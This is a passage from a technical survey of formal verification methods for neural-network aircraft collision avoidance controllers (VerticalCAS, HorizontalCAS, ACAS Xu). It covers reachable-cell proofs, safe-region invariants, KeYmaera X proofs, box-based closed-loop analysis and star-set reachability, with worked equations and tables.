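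$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A(c)} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i} P(c')$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th response to advisory *a*, and *Cᵢ* is the set of cells it can lead to. NMAC cells have *P* = 1. As an example, consider a cell that can yield weak left or COC, each with three possible responses of probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the worst cells these responses can lead to have *P* values of 0, 0.01 and 0.04 for weak left, and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08 for COC, the weighted sums are 0.0125 and 0.03. The cell's *P* is the larger value, 0.03. Repeating this calculation over all cells until the values converge gives the bound.

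Katz and colleagues also dropped the hand-made grid. Their program starts with one cell for the whole space and uses the verification tool to find which advisories are possible in it. If there is more than one, the program splits the cell and checks each part in the same way, down to a minimum size. Before each check, it runs the network on the corners of the cell, and if two corners give different advisories, it splits the cell without calling the tool. Cells stay large where one advisory holds throughout and are small along the boundaries between advisories, where a fixed grid causes most of its errors. A second round of splitting, during the probability calculation, refines the cells that matter most for safety.

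## Proofs that reduce the closed loop to one-step conditions on the networks

The cell method follows the aircraft forward second by second, and its computed set gains extra states at every step. Other proofs use the equations of motion only once, to derive the states in which each advisory is still safe to issue. A verification tool then checks that the network never issues an advisory outside the states derived for it. If the check succeeds, every decision made in a safe state leads to another safe state, so by induction the system stays safe for any number of decisions.

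### Safe regions for a vertical advisory

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, tried this on VerticalCAS networks larger than those in the cell proof. Each of the nine networks has six hidden layers of 45 units. Their inputs are the intruder's relative altitude *h*, the ownship's climb rate, tau (again the time until loss of horizontal separation) and, as an extra input, the intruder's climb rate.

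Each advisory sets a target climb rate and a minimum acceleration. CL1500, for example, tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) or faster, and to accelerate at no less than a quarter of gravity (8.04 ft/s²) until then. If the ownship starts at climb rate *v*own and obeys as weakly as the advisory allows, its altitude after *t* seconds is

$$h_n(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{a}{2}t^2+v_{own}t & \text{while } t<\dfrac{v_{lo}-v_{own}}{a}\\[2mm] v_{lo}t-\dfrac{(v_{lo}-v_{own})^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

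where *a* is the minimum acceleration and *v*lo the target rate. An ownship that obeys more vigorously is higher than this. An intruder in level flight is therefore safe if it is more than 100 ft below the curve from the moment the aircraft lose horizontal separation until they regain it. The network does not know the closing speed, so Julian and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the aircraft never regain it.

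This definition is too strict for intruders above the ownship. An aircraft that climbs forever passes through every altitude above it, so CL1500 would count as unsafe even with an intruder 5,000 ft higher. In practice the system can change its advisory a second later. An advisory is therefore called "safeable" if, after the ownship has followed it for one second, either the strongest climb or the strongest descent that the system can issue still avoids the NMAC.

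Take an ownship descending at 30 ft/s that receives CL1500. After one second at exactly 8.04 ft/s², it is 26 ft lower and descending at 22 ft/s. The strongest advisories that VerticalCAS allows after CL1500 are SCL1500 and SDES1500, which ask for the same 1,500 ft/min up or down but with a third of gravity (10.7 ft/s²). The edges of the resulting regions are:

| tau (s) | CL1500 held throughout: safe only if *h* is below (ft) | One second of CL1500, then a switch: unsafe if *h* is between (ft) |
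|---|---|---|
| 2 | −156 | −148 and 49 |
| 4 | −156 | −144 and −1 |
| 5 | −149 | −128 and −26 |
| 6 | −135 | −104 and −51 |
| 7 | −113 | −79 and −76 |
| 8 | −88 | no such altitude |

In the drawing below, # marks the intruder altitudes at which CL1500 is not safeable.

```
 h (ft)
   80    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   60    #  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   40    #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .
   20    #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .
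    0    #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .
  -20    #  #  #  #  .  .  .  .
  -40    #  #  #  #  #  .  .  .
  -60    #  #  #  #  #  #  .  .
  -80    #  #  #  #  #  #  .  .
 -100    #  #  #  #  #  #  .  .
 -120    #  #  #  #  #  .  .  .
 -140    #  #  #  #  .  .  .  .
 -160    .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
tau (s)  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
```

With more than about seven seconds left, one second of CL1500 at this climb rate does not prevent a safe escape, because the ownship still has time to pass above or below the intruder. The region in the paper is somewhat larger because it also allows for an ownship that responds more strongly to the advisory during the first second.

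### From curved regions to network queries

Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, but the region has curved edges and is not convex, so Julian and colleagues changed the region in three ways. They replaced the exact climb rate with 100 bands, each 2 ft/s wide, and used the worst rate in each band, which enlarges the region. They replaced each curve with line segments. They also cut the region into slices of tau, each bounded by one line above and one below.

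The lines have to err on the side of caution. The lower edge of the region above bends upwards, so its tangents lie below it and include a few extra states, whereas a line joining two points on the curve would cut off unsafe ones. The researchers remove states where no advisory works from the search, so the approximation of those states has to leave some out rather than include extra ones. A tangent at the middle of a two-second segment is only about 5 ft off at its ends when the acceleration is a third of gravity, and with segments of an eighth of a second the error is about a quarter of an inch. A separate run of 143,048 queries, with five segment lengths and both kinds of line, found 1,476 counterexamples in every configuration.

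For each slice, one query checks whether the network for this previous advisory gives CL1500 the best score anywhere in the slice. Like ReluVal, Reluplex returns either an example or a proof that none exists. The main run of 42,032 queries took 11 hours on nine threads. It found 3,957 counterexamples, or 9.4% of the queries (the paper prints 9.14%), with at least one in each of the nine networks. Reluplex found no violation for 23 of the 65 allowed combinations of previous and new advisory, which amounts to a proof for those combinations. About two thirds of the counterexamples, 2,605, were cases of COC.

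These counts are not collision rates, because each query returns at most one counterexample and finer slicing therefore gives a larger count. For the same network, with COC as the previous advisory, the main run found 456 counterexamples and a separate run with finer slicing found 1,476.

Some of the failures are real mistakes, such as advising COC when an intruder is close in both altitude and time. Others occur because the requirement is strict. The unsafe regions of CL1500 and DES1500 (descend at 1,500 ft/min or faster) can meet at a single point, where no other advisory is safeable either. A network would have to switch from one to the other exactly there, and Julian and colleagues accept that no trained network will do this in every situation. They proposed a weaker condition, "safeable2", which applies only to states where at least two advisories are safeable.

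VerticalCAS also makes the condition harder to meet by giving the network tau = 6 whenever tau is under six seconds. It does this because the underlying policy tends to advise COC once an NMAC is unavoidable. In the drawing, CL1500 is unsafe for an intruder 20 ft above at tau = 3 and acceptable at tau = 6, but the network receives the same input in both cases.

### The critical set

At the 2022 High Confidence Software and Systems conference, Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, presented a related method that first finds where the controller's choice matters at all. They divide the states into four kinds:

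- safeable: the ownship can still avoid the intruder on the next step, whatever it does now;
- critical: it can do so only if it chooses the right action now;
- unsafe: no action now guarantees that it can avoid the intruder on the next step;
- fail: a collision is unavoidable or already happening.

Only the critical states need checking. (The word "safeable" here describes a state, while Julian and colleagues apply it to an advisory.)

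The test case is a simplified vertical game, not VerticalCAS. Two aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speeds, and the intruder steers to hit the ownship. The ownship can accelerate at up to 0.2 pixels/s² and the intruder at only 0.15, which makes escape possible. For each critical state, two formulas give the smallest relative acceleration with which the intruder passes safely above and the largest with which it passes safely below. Any value in between is unsafe. Both formulas are nonlinear but monotone, so a constant bound is easy to compute for each small cube of states. The solver Z3 then checks whether the network, which has two hidden layers of 16 units, can produce an acceleration in the unsafe interval.

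Of 23.2 million cubes, 185,000 (about 0.8%) were critical. Genin and colleagues proved the network safe in 21,400 of these and found counterexamples in over 90% of the rest, so most of the failed proofs were due to the network rather than the approximation. In a random sample, only 9.9% of scenarios reached a critical cube. This result is more favorable to the network than the proof results, but it is little evidence about the encounters that a collision avoidance system is meant to handle.

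### Invariants and unlimited time

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, put the induction on a formal footing. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in it. The method starts from a proof that a whole family of control choices is safe. From this proof it takes an invariant *I*, a set of states that the system never leaves while it keeps to those choices, and a monitor *M*, a formula for which choices are allowed in a given state. The network *N* then has to satisfy one condition:

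$$I(s)\ \text{and}\ a = N(s)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad M(s,a)$$

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a simple car that must stay at a position *p* greater than zero. Its controller picks a new velocity *v* at least every *T* seconds. The invariant is *p* > 0 and the monitor is *p* + *Tv* > 0. With *T* = 2 s and *p* = 10 m, any velocity above −5 m/s is allowed. The car moves at constant velocity between decisions, so if its position is positive at both ends of the interval, it is positive throughout, and the proof holds in continuous time.

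Realistic monitors contain polynomials, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues also bound the curves with line segments. When a verifier finds a violation of the linear version, it identifies a region of inputs on which the network is a single linear function. Their tool puts that function into the original polynomial condition, uses an exact solver to check whether a violation remains, and reports a counterexample only if one does.

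For collision avoidance, they took an invariant from Jeannin and colleagues' earlier work on ACAS X and checked networks of the same design as those of Julian and colleagues, with 270 ReLUs each. The intruder flies level, *h* is between −8,000 and 8,000 ft, the ownship's climb rate is between −100 and 100 ft/s, and tau is between 6 and 40 seconds. They ignored COC advisories. In the table, DNC and DND mean "do not climb" and "do not descend", DES and CL mean "descend" and "climb", a leading S marks a strengthened advisory, and the numbers are in ft/min.

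| Previous advisory | Julian and colleagues: unsafe COC | Julian and colleagues: other unsafe advisories | Teuber and colleagues: verdict without COC | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COC | 359 | 97 | not checked | – | – |
| DNC | 438 | 117 | safe | – | 0.35 |
| DND | 249 | 200 | safe | – | 0.28 |
| DES1500 | 284 | 143 | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| CL1500 | 223 | 138 | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
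| SDES1500 | 281 | 129 | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| SCL1500 | 238 | 216 | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| SDES2500 | 324 | 127 | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| SCL2500 | 209 | 185 | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

The counterexamples include simulated collisions. In one, the network reversed the previous advisory from CL1500 to SDES1500, which led to an NMAC six seconds later. Five of the six level-flight collisions shown in the paper begin with such a reversal. Reversals are slow, since going from a 25 ft/s climb to a 25 ft/s descent at a third of gravity takes 4.7 seconds.

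For DNC and DND, Julian and colleagues found unsafe advisories other than COC, whereas Teuber and colleagues proved that there are none. The results probably differ because the earlier search included states with less than six seconds left and states outside the invariant, and because it enlarged the unsafe regions. The exact solver also mattered, because the proof for DNC failed with line segments alone.

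The two proofs don't establish unlimited-time safety for VerticalCAS. An encounter starts with COC as the previous advisory, but nobody checked the COC network against the invariant, and COC was the advisory that failed most often in the earlier search. The DNC network can also issue CL1500, which switches control to a network that failed the check. Because the check stops at tau = 6, it doesn't cover advisory changes in the last six seconds. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for DNC and DND.

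### What the invariant buys and what it costs

Safe regions have the clearest advantage over following sets when an intruder stays directly above or below the ownship. The cell method covers this case only once the set stops changing. A safe region covers it directly because it already assumes that the aircraft never separate horizontally. It is also defined by a formula, so it doesn't grow by a whole cell each second, which is what made the horizontal cell proof fail at equal speeds. Once the physics part of the proof is done, a retrained network needs only a new network check.

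Teuber and colleagues compared their tool with four closed-loop tools on a problem in which one car follows another. Of those four, only NNV proved anything, taking 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving from 0.009% of the states. Their own tool covered all of the states for unlimited time in 124 seconds. The comparison favours their tool because the problem has a simple, known invariant, which is that the gap must be long enough for an emergency stop.

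The method cannot start without such a formula. *CESAR* (2023) describes a program that can synthesise the conditions under which each action is safe, for instance when a train may still accelerate before the end of its track. More complicated motion remains a problem. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports that the tools could not handle the drone's dynamics over unlimited time, and turns instead to two simpler tasks, one with a finite horizon and one without the full dynamics.

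The condition also applies in states that earlier advisories keep the aircraft from reaching, so a network can fail it because of advice it would never give in flight. The cell method ignores such states. A smaller invariant would also exclude them, but finding one requires knowing where the networks steer the aircraft, which the set computation determines.

Prebet and colleagues later applied the method to highway driving, with reaction times and braking force that vary within bounds, and found numerous counterexamples in two trained networks. The 2024 proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) adds bounded errors in sensing, computation and actuation, and treats the problem as a game between the controller and the errors. For VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and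 colleagues, 2026) uses a different one-step check, which tests whether the network agrees with the lookup table. The method stores the table's answer wherever the network disagrees, so the result can be only as safe as the table.

### Why vertical encounters suit the method better

All three collision avoidance studies chose vertical encounters because of their geometry. The horizontal motion enters only through tau, which counts down regardless of the advisory. The ownship's altitude is a polynomial in time, and climbing harder always puts it higher, so two extreme trajectories bound every path a pilot might fly.

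Turning has none of these properties. The time of closest approach depends on the turn. Holding an advisory forever does not guarantee safety either, because an ownship that holds a strong turn at 700 ft/s flies a circle with a radius of about 13,400 ft and returns to its starting point after 120 seconds. The speed range of the ACAS Xu networks includes hovering intruders, and the ownship could meet one again on its second lap.

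The difficulty is the invariant, a formula describing every combination of position, heading and the two speeds from which some sequence of turns still avoids the intruder. The motion over a single second is not the obstacle, since it is linear in the velocity components. With perfect tracking and a straight-flying intruder, such a set exists, but its boundary depends on when turns begin and end, and so on sines and cosines of unknown angles, which the tool of Teuber and colleagues cannot handle because it accepts only polynomials.

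## Clavière and colleagues: following encounters in continuous time

Without a formula for the safe states of a turning encounter, the alternative is to follow the encounter itself, as Clavière and colleagues, from Collins Aerospace and two French aerospace institutes, did for five of the public ACAS Xu networks. Like Julian and Kochenderfer, they compute over-approximations forward in time, but they analyse each starting cell separately instead of laying a grid over the whole encounter space. They also bound the aircraft's motion at every moment, rather than only once a second as in the cell method.

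Clavière and colleagues analyse the whole system because of a certification problem. Aviation standards require engineers to refine the system's requirements into a complete specification for each component and show that the component meets it. A network trained on examples has no such specification. They therefore state the requirement for the aircraft and the controller together, that no reachable state may be a collision.

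### A controller that acts one second late

The model joins continuous aircraft motion to a controller that runs once every *T* = 1 second. Run *j* samples the state at time *jT* and picks the network that belongs to the command now in force. Its result takes effect only when the next run begins:

$$u_{j+1} = \arg\min N_{u_j}\big(\mathrm{Pre}(s(jT))\big),\qquad u(t) = u_{j+1}\ \text{ for }\ (j+1)T \le t < (j+2)T$$

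Pre converts positions to range and bearing and scales the numbers for the network. The ownship always flies an advisory based on a state between one and two seconds old. The turn rate still jumps instantly to its new value, which the researchers call unrealistic but common in such models.

In the test case both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so tau stays at zero. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s in a straight line. An encounter starts with COC in force and the intruder 8,000 ft away, the assumed range of the ownship's sensors. It ends safely when the distance between the aircraft exceeds 8,000 ft, and it fails if the distance drops below 500 ft. The analysis covers 20 seconds.

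The networks can advise turns when the intruder is up to 60,760 ft away. A head-on intruder closing at 1,300 ft/s takes 46 seconds to reach the collision circle from that distance, but under six seconds from 8,000 ft, where the test starts. The test therefore resembles an encounter in which the sensors detect the intruder late, and a one-second delay uses up much of the time available.

The paper does not calculate how the delay affects separation. In the head-on encounter from 8,000 ft, the delay shortens the ownship's turn before closest approach from 6.1 to 5.1 seconds and reduces the closest distance from about 690 ft to about 485 ft.

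That is an NMAC, and the networks cannot prevent it, because the test case fixes the first second at COC and the best the ownship can do afterwards is a steady strong turn. No networks could therefore have made a complete proof possible in this test case. The shortfall is small, since the late turn would just clear 500 ft if the sensors reached about 8,100 ft. The unavoidable NMACs are also rare, because they require an intruder that would pass within about 15 ft if both aircraft flew straight.

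There is some doubt about the motion equations. Slides by Clavière and colleagues from November 2020 give the intruder's position in axes that turn with the ownship, with *x* to the right and *y* ahead. The printed equations are

$$\dot x = -v_{int}\sin\psi,\qquad \dot y = v_{int}\cos\psi - v_{own},\qquad \dot\psi = -u$$

Axes that turn with the ownship also need a term +*uy* in the first equation and −*ux* in the second. At 8,000 ft and 3 degrees per second, the missing term is 419 ft/s. Without it, the intruder's bearing does not shift as the ownship turns, so the networks would receive wrong inputs. The omission may be only a slip on the slides. If the program used the printed form, its results do not describe real aircraft. The head-on distances would then be about 590 ft without the delay and 415 ft with it, so the late turn would still end in an NMAC.

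### Enclosing the motion

Clavière and colleagues represent states by boxes. Each box gives an interval for *x*, *y*, the relative heading and the two speeds, and carries one command. Validated simulation, which they run with the tool DynIBEX, integrates the equations of motion for the entire box and returns boxes guaranteed to contain every solution. The usual algorithm first finds a rough box for the whole time interval, using a fixed-point theorem to guarantee that no solution leaves it. It then computes a tighter box for the end of the time interval by taking an ordinary numerical integration step and adding a bound on that step's error. The collision check uses the rough box, and the next step starts from the tighter one.

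A single rough box for a full second would be far too large. If the intruder moves 1,300 ft diagonally relative to the ownship, the smallest box around that path is 919 ft on a side, and two of its corners are 650 ft from the path. An encounter with a true separation of 1,100 ft could then appear to be an NMAC. The researchers divide each second into ten intervals, so each box is about 92 ft on a side and its corners are at most 65 ft from the path.

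### Enclosing the networks

For the networks they use abstract interpretation, which replaces each operation in a program with one that works on sets and returns a set at least as large as the true result. The paper's example of a small network has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

$$a = \max(0,\,-x_1+4x_2+5),\quad b = \max(0,\,3x_1-8x_2+6),\quad out = -0.5a + b + 2$$

For the inputs 1 and 2, the output is −4. If the first input ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and the second from 1.9 to 2.1, then *a* lies between 11.5 and 12.5. The expression inside *b* lies between −8.1 and −5.9, so *b* is zero, and the output lies between −4.25 and −3.75. A single pass gives these bounds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the two ranges.

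Plain intervals widen quickly in larger networks because they don't capture that many units depend on the same inputs. ReluVal, which the researchers use here, reduces this problem by carrying linear formulas in the inputs through the layers. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues name DeepPoly as an alternative in their French summary of the work, *Vérification formelle de la sûreté d'un système contrôlé par réseaux de neurones* (2021).

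The result is five intervals, one per advisory score. The analysis can exclude an advisory only if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of some other advisory. This test ignores how the scores depend on each other. If weak left always scores one point more than COC, and COC ranges from 10 to 13, then weak left ranges from 11 to 14. The network never advises weak left in this box, but the intervals overlap, so the analysis still has to follow that advisory.

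*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) makes a related criticism of methods that use one tool for the motion and another for the network, noting that they lose dependencies at each switch between tools. Here, when the network analysis starts, the box of positions and headings no longer contains information about which position went with which heading.

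### Branching and joining

When several advisories remain possible, the analysis makes one copy of the box for each, so 20 steps could produce nearly 10¹⁴ branches.

To avoid this, the researchers limit the number of boxes at each step. Above the limit, they replace the two boxes with the same command whose centres are closest with the smallest box that contains both. They repeat this until the number is within the limit, so the running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The limit cannot be below five, because there are five commands and boxes with different commands cannot merge. They set it to five, which is the fastest and least precise choice.

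Joining branches adds states that no history produces. For example, if the ownship turns strong left for a second in one branch and strong right in another, then receives COC in both, the relative headings differ by 6°. The joined box contains every heading in between, a width of 0.105 radians, more than ten times that of a starting cell. After five more seconds at 600 ft/s, this spreads the intruder's possible positions over about 310 ft.

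The distance measure makes such joins more likely because it is the Euclidean distance between the centres, which combines feet and radians without scaling them. A heading difference of 0.1 radians counts the same as 0.1 feet, so two boxes in nearly the same place are treated as almost identical even if their headings differ. Scaling the heading by the distance the intruder has yet to fly would probably have been better.

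### The run and its result

Clavière and colleagues divided the 8,000 ft circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft, and the headings at each arc into 316 intervals of 0.01 radians. This gives 198,764 starting cells, which are independent and can be analyzed in parallel. When the analysis could not prove a cell safe, they split it into eight by halving it in *x*, *y* and heading, and did this once more if necessary. One starting cell can require up to 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 analyses.

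The run took about 12 days on a 24-core machine and proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. If all cores were busy throughout, it used about 6,900 core-hours, compared with 227 CPU-hours for the network queries in the HorizontalCAS proof. The networks here are more than twice as large, but the HorizontalCAS proof covers unlimited time and any tau, while this one covers 20 seconds at equal altitude. Both proofs fix the two speeds at single values, so this one does not cover an intruder flying at 601 ft/s.

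Clavière and colleagues could prove safety for about 75% of the starting states in which the intruder approaches from the front left or front right, and for 85% to 100% of those in other directions. The analysis took about 50,000 seconds for each 500 ft of the circle in the difficult directions, and around 1,000 seconds or less elsewhere. Twenty of the slow stretches out of a hundred would account for almost all of the 12 days.

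They propose that an aircraft could check the map of proved and unproved states when it first detects an intruder, and switch to a more robust controller if the encounter begins in an unproved state. The unproved regions could also show where to generate more training data. The map is roughly symmetric between left and right, as the geometry requires, and they suggest that this symmetry could help build trust in the system.

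A monitor of this kind would need a map for every pair of speeds, with each cell covering a range of speeds. It would also need a fallback controller known to be safe in the unproved states, and no such controller exists for the head-on collisions described above.

### Why 9.7% remained unproved

The researchers left the search for actual collisions among the unproved states to future work. They suggest that the critical situations are those in which the intruder comes from the side. Another possible explanation does not involve the networks.

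The algorithm counts a cell as proved only if every box has left the 8,000 ft circle within 20 seconds. Many harmless encounters take longer. For example, an intruder may start directly to the right of the ownship, on a heading 30° to the left of the ownship's. If both aircraft fly straight, they never come closer than about 4,100 ft, but the intruder stays in range for 39 seconds. The algorithm would return the cell containing this encounter as unproved.

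In straight flight the relative velocity is constant, so the time in range depends only on the starting position and heading. A rough calculation on this basis suggests that the intruder would still be in range after 20 seconds in about 12% of the starting states. The intruder is never within 20° of dead ahead in these states, and in most it is between 45° and 105° to one side, which resembles the pattern the researchers found. The 12% is more than the share they left unproved, so the advised turns must have ended some of these encounters sooner. Still, a longer horizon might have raised the proved share considerably, and the low proved share for intruders from the side is weak evidence of a fault in the networks there.

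The choice of starting headings also affects the 90.3%. Every arc has the same 316 headings, a little over half a full turn. They are the headings that point into the circle. But the circle moves with the ownship, and the range changes at the rate

$$\dot\rho = v_{int}\cos(\psi-\theta) - v_{own}\cos\theta$$

An intruder directly behind the ownship and flying towards it is 100 ft/s slower, so it falls back and the encounter ends almost immediately. Integrating over the circle shows that the range is already growing in about 30% of the starting states. If Clavière and colleagues proved all of these safe, they proved about 86% of the others safe.

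The same choice leaves out slower traffic that the ownship overtakes. An intruder directly ahead of the ownship on the same heading points out of the circle, so it is not a starting state, even though the ownship gains on it at 100 ft/s. If both aircraft fly straight, every direct collision course that the choice leaves out takes more than 20 seconds to reach the 500 ft circle, so adding these states without extending the horizon would not have tested them properly.

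### Collisions between the one-second checks

Clavière and colleagues call the earlier proof by Julian and Kochenderfer "not totally sound" because it examines only discrete instants. In their own head-on test case with the late turn, the aircraft are 515 ft apart after six seconds and 1,221 ft apart after seven. Checking once a second would miss the NMAC, in which the aircraft pass within 485 ft of each other.

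A large enough separation at the checks rules this out. Suppose the aircraft are at least *S* apart at two successive checks and the intruder moves a distance *c* relative to the ownship in between, in a straight line. The closest they can come is when the midpoint of that line is the nearest point, which gives

$$d_{min} \ge \sqrt{S^2 - (c/2)^2}$$

Setting this to 500 ft gives the separation that the checks must show. The ownship's turning during the second adds less than 10 ft.

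| Closing speed (ft/s) | Time to cross the collision circle (s) | Separation needed at every check (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 385 (HorizontalCAS) | 2.60 | 536 |
| 1,300 (this test case) | 0.77 | 820 |
| 2,400 (fastest ACAS Xu aircraft) | 0.42 | 1,300 |

The HorizontalCAS proof shows that the aircraft are at least 1,046 ft apart at every check, and the formula then gives a separation of over 1,020 ft between checks. The closing speed alone gives a looser bound of roughly 850 ft. The objection is therefore correct about the method but does not affect that result. It would affect a proof at ACAS Xu speeds that used only the 500 ft limit at each check, such as a "safe" verdict from Bak and Tran.

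Clavière and colleagues also object that the cell method explores the entire state space, including states that no encounter reaches. That is true of its network queries, which make up most of the computation. But the fixed grid also allows the reachable set to converge, which extends the proof to unlimited time. An analysis that follows separate boxes has no comparable mechanism, so it needs a time horizon, and the choice of 20 seconds influences the result.

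### Later work

Clavière developed the method into a tool called SAMBA. The group compared it with two others, NNV and VENMAS, on three systems: a vertical collision avoidance system, ACAS Xu, and a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues (2022) report in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* that at least one tool solved 97.3% of the 225 problems. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 90.3%, because each problem covers only a chosen starting state with some uncertainty around it.

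VENMAS encodes the problem exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, so it requires linear motion and could run only on the vertical system, where it was slow over long horizons. NNV did better than SAMBA on the vertical system because its tighter sets leave fewer possible advisories and so fewer branches. Computing the motion took 95% of NNV's running time and the networks only 5%. This suggests that faster network verifiers alone would do little to speed up NNV, and that simplifying the motion would help more.

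Clavière also co-authored *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021), which combines the networks with a stored part of the lookup table so that the networks don't have to be trusted everywhere. The paper fixes the speeds at 438 and 414 ft/s, divides the encounter space into 304,000 boxes, and checks whether every advisory the network can give in a box is one that the table gives there. Where the check fails, the aircraft uses the table. With the public ACAS Xu networks, about 13% of the boxes fail, and storing them takes 974 kB at 24 bytes each. With networks the group trained itself, the failed boxes take about 4 kB.

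*Soutenance de thèse* (2023), ISAE-SUPAERO's announcement of Clavière's thesis defence, presents the comparison of the networks with the tables and the closed-loop analysis as the two halves of the work. The comparison can support certification without a model of the aircraft's motion, provided the authorities accept the tables as the standard of safe behaviour. The closed-loop analysis does not depend on the tables, but computing time limits the speeds, ranges and time horizons it covers.

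## Manzanas Lopez and colleagues: star sets on selected encounters

Star sets keep linear relations between an aircraft's position and its heading, which boxes like those of Clavière and colleagues lose. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (2021), Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used star sets to follow ten chosen encounters at equal altitude and found that none ends in an NMAC. They extended the work in a journal article, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023).

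### How a star set passes through a network

A star set consists of a centre *c*, some basis vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, and linear constraints on how much of each vector to add:

$$\Theta=\{\,c+\alpha_1v_1+\dots+\alpha_mv_m \;:\; C\alpha\le d\,\}$$

Two operations on a star set are exact and take little computation. Applying an affine map *Wx* + *b* replaces the centre *c* with *Wc* + *b* and each basis vector *v* with *Wv*, and leaves the constraints unchanged. Keeping only the points with *Hx* ≤ *g* adds the constraint *HV*α ≤ *g* − *Hc*, where *V* is the matrix of basis vectors, and leaves the centre and basis vectors unchanged. Bak and Tran call the same object an AH-polytope.

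Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to push a star through a ReLU network with these two operations. For example, suppose the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer with two units computes 3*x*₁ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2 before the ReLUs. The first value lies between −3 and 3, so its ReLU keeps the positive values and sets the negative ones to zero. The method cuts the star where the value is zero and treats each side separately.

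| Step | Centre | *v*₁ | *v*₂ | Constraint added to −1 ≤ α₁, α₂ ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input square | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | none |
| After the linear map | (0, 2) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | none |
| First ReLU, positive side | (0, 2) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | α₁ ≥ 0 |
| First ReLU, negative side | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | α₁ ≤ 0 |

The positive side is a parallelogram with corners (0, 1), (0, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 2). The negative side becomes the line segment from (0, 0) to (0, 3), which extends below the parallelogram. Their union is not convex, so the method has to carry two stars from here on. The second value lies between 0 and 4, so its ReLU changes nothing and needs no cut.

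Now suppose the two outputs are the scores of two advisories and the lower score wins. On the negative side the first score is zero, so the first advisory wins. On the positive side, the second advisory wins where 3α₁ > 2 + α₁ + α₂. Because α₁ and α₂ are still the original input coordinates, this inequality describes a set of inputs, the triangle with corners (0.5, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). The method can follow that triangle, one sixteenth of the square, under the second advisory and the rest under the first. Plain intervals would give scores of 0 to 3 and 0 to 4, which overlap, so the analysis would have to follow the whole square under both advisories.

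In the worst case, each ReLU in a network doubles the number of stars. Tran and colleagues report that the actual number is usually far smaller. They also give a faster version that never cuts. It adds a new variable for the output of each uncertain ReLU and bounds it by a triangle, which in the example means

$$\alpha_3\ge 0,\qquad \alpha_3\ge 3\alpha_1,\qquad \alpha_3\le \tfrac{1}{2}(3\alpha_1+3)$$

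This keeps one star per layer but includes extra points. For the input (0, −1), the true scores are 0 and 1, but the triangle allows a first score of up to 1.5, so it cannot determine which advisory is chosen. On open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu networks, Tran and colleagues found that the exact version ran about 19 times as fast as Reluplex, using several processor cores, and the triangle version ran 118 times as fast.

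### One second of flight as a matrix

With velocity components in the state instead of the heading, the motion under one advisory is linear. For a turn of *u* radians in one second, the ownship's next state is

$$\begin{aligned}x'&=x+\tfrac{\sin u}{u}\,v_x-\tfrac{1-\cos u}{u}\,v_y, & v_x'&=\cos u\;v_x-\sin u\;v_y\\ y'&=y+\tfrac{1-\cos u}{u}\,v_x+\tfrac{\sin u}{u}\,v_y, & v_y'&=\sin u\;v_x+\cos u\;v_y\end{aligned}$$

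For a strong left turn, sin *u*/*u* is 0.9995 and (1 − cos *u*)/*u* is 0.0262. Each advisory has its own matrix, and every term is a fixed number times a state variable, so the update maps star sets exactly. If the turn rate were uncertain, the formula would multiply two unknowns and the result would no longer be exact.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues keep the heading in their model, but the difference is unimportant because only the ownship's position varies in their starting sets. The ownship's heading, the intruder's state and both speeds are exact. All starting points that have received the same sequence of advisories therefore have the same heading, and each step moves them the same distance in the same direction. The motion itself never enlarges a set, so the difficulty lies in the networks and their inputs.

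### The ten encounters

As in the study by Clavière and colleagues, the model uses the five networks for tau = 0 and an intruder that flies straight. It issues an advisory every two seconds, while the real system does so every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose two seconds as a compromise, since very frequent changes could make the aircraft switch back and forth and rare ones could lead to a crash. A proof for a two-second period doesn't carry over to a one-second period, because the aircraft would receive different advisories at different places.

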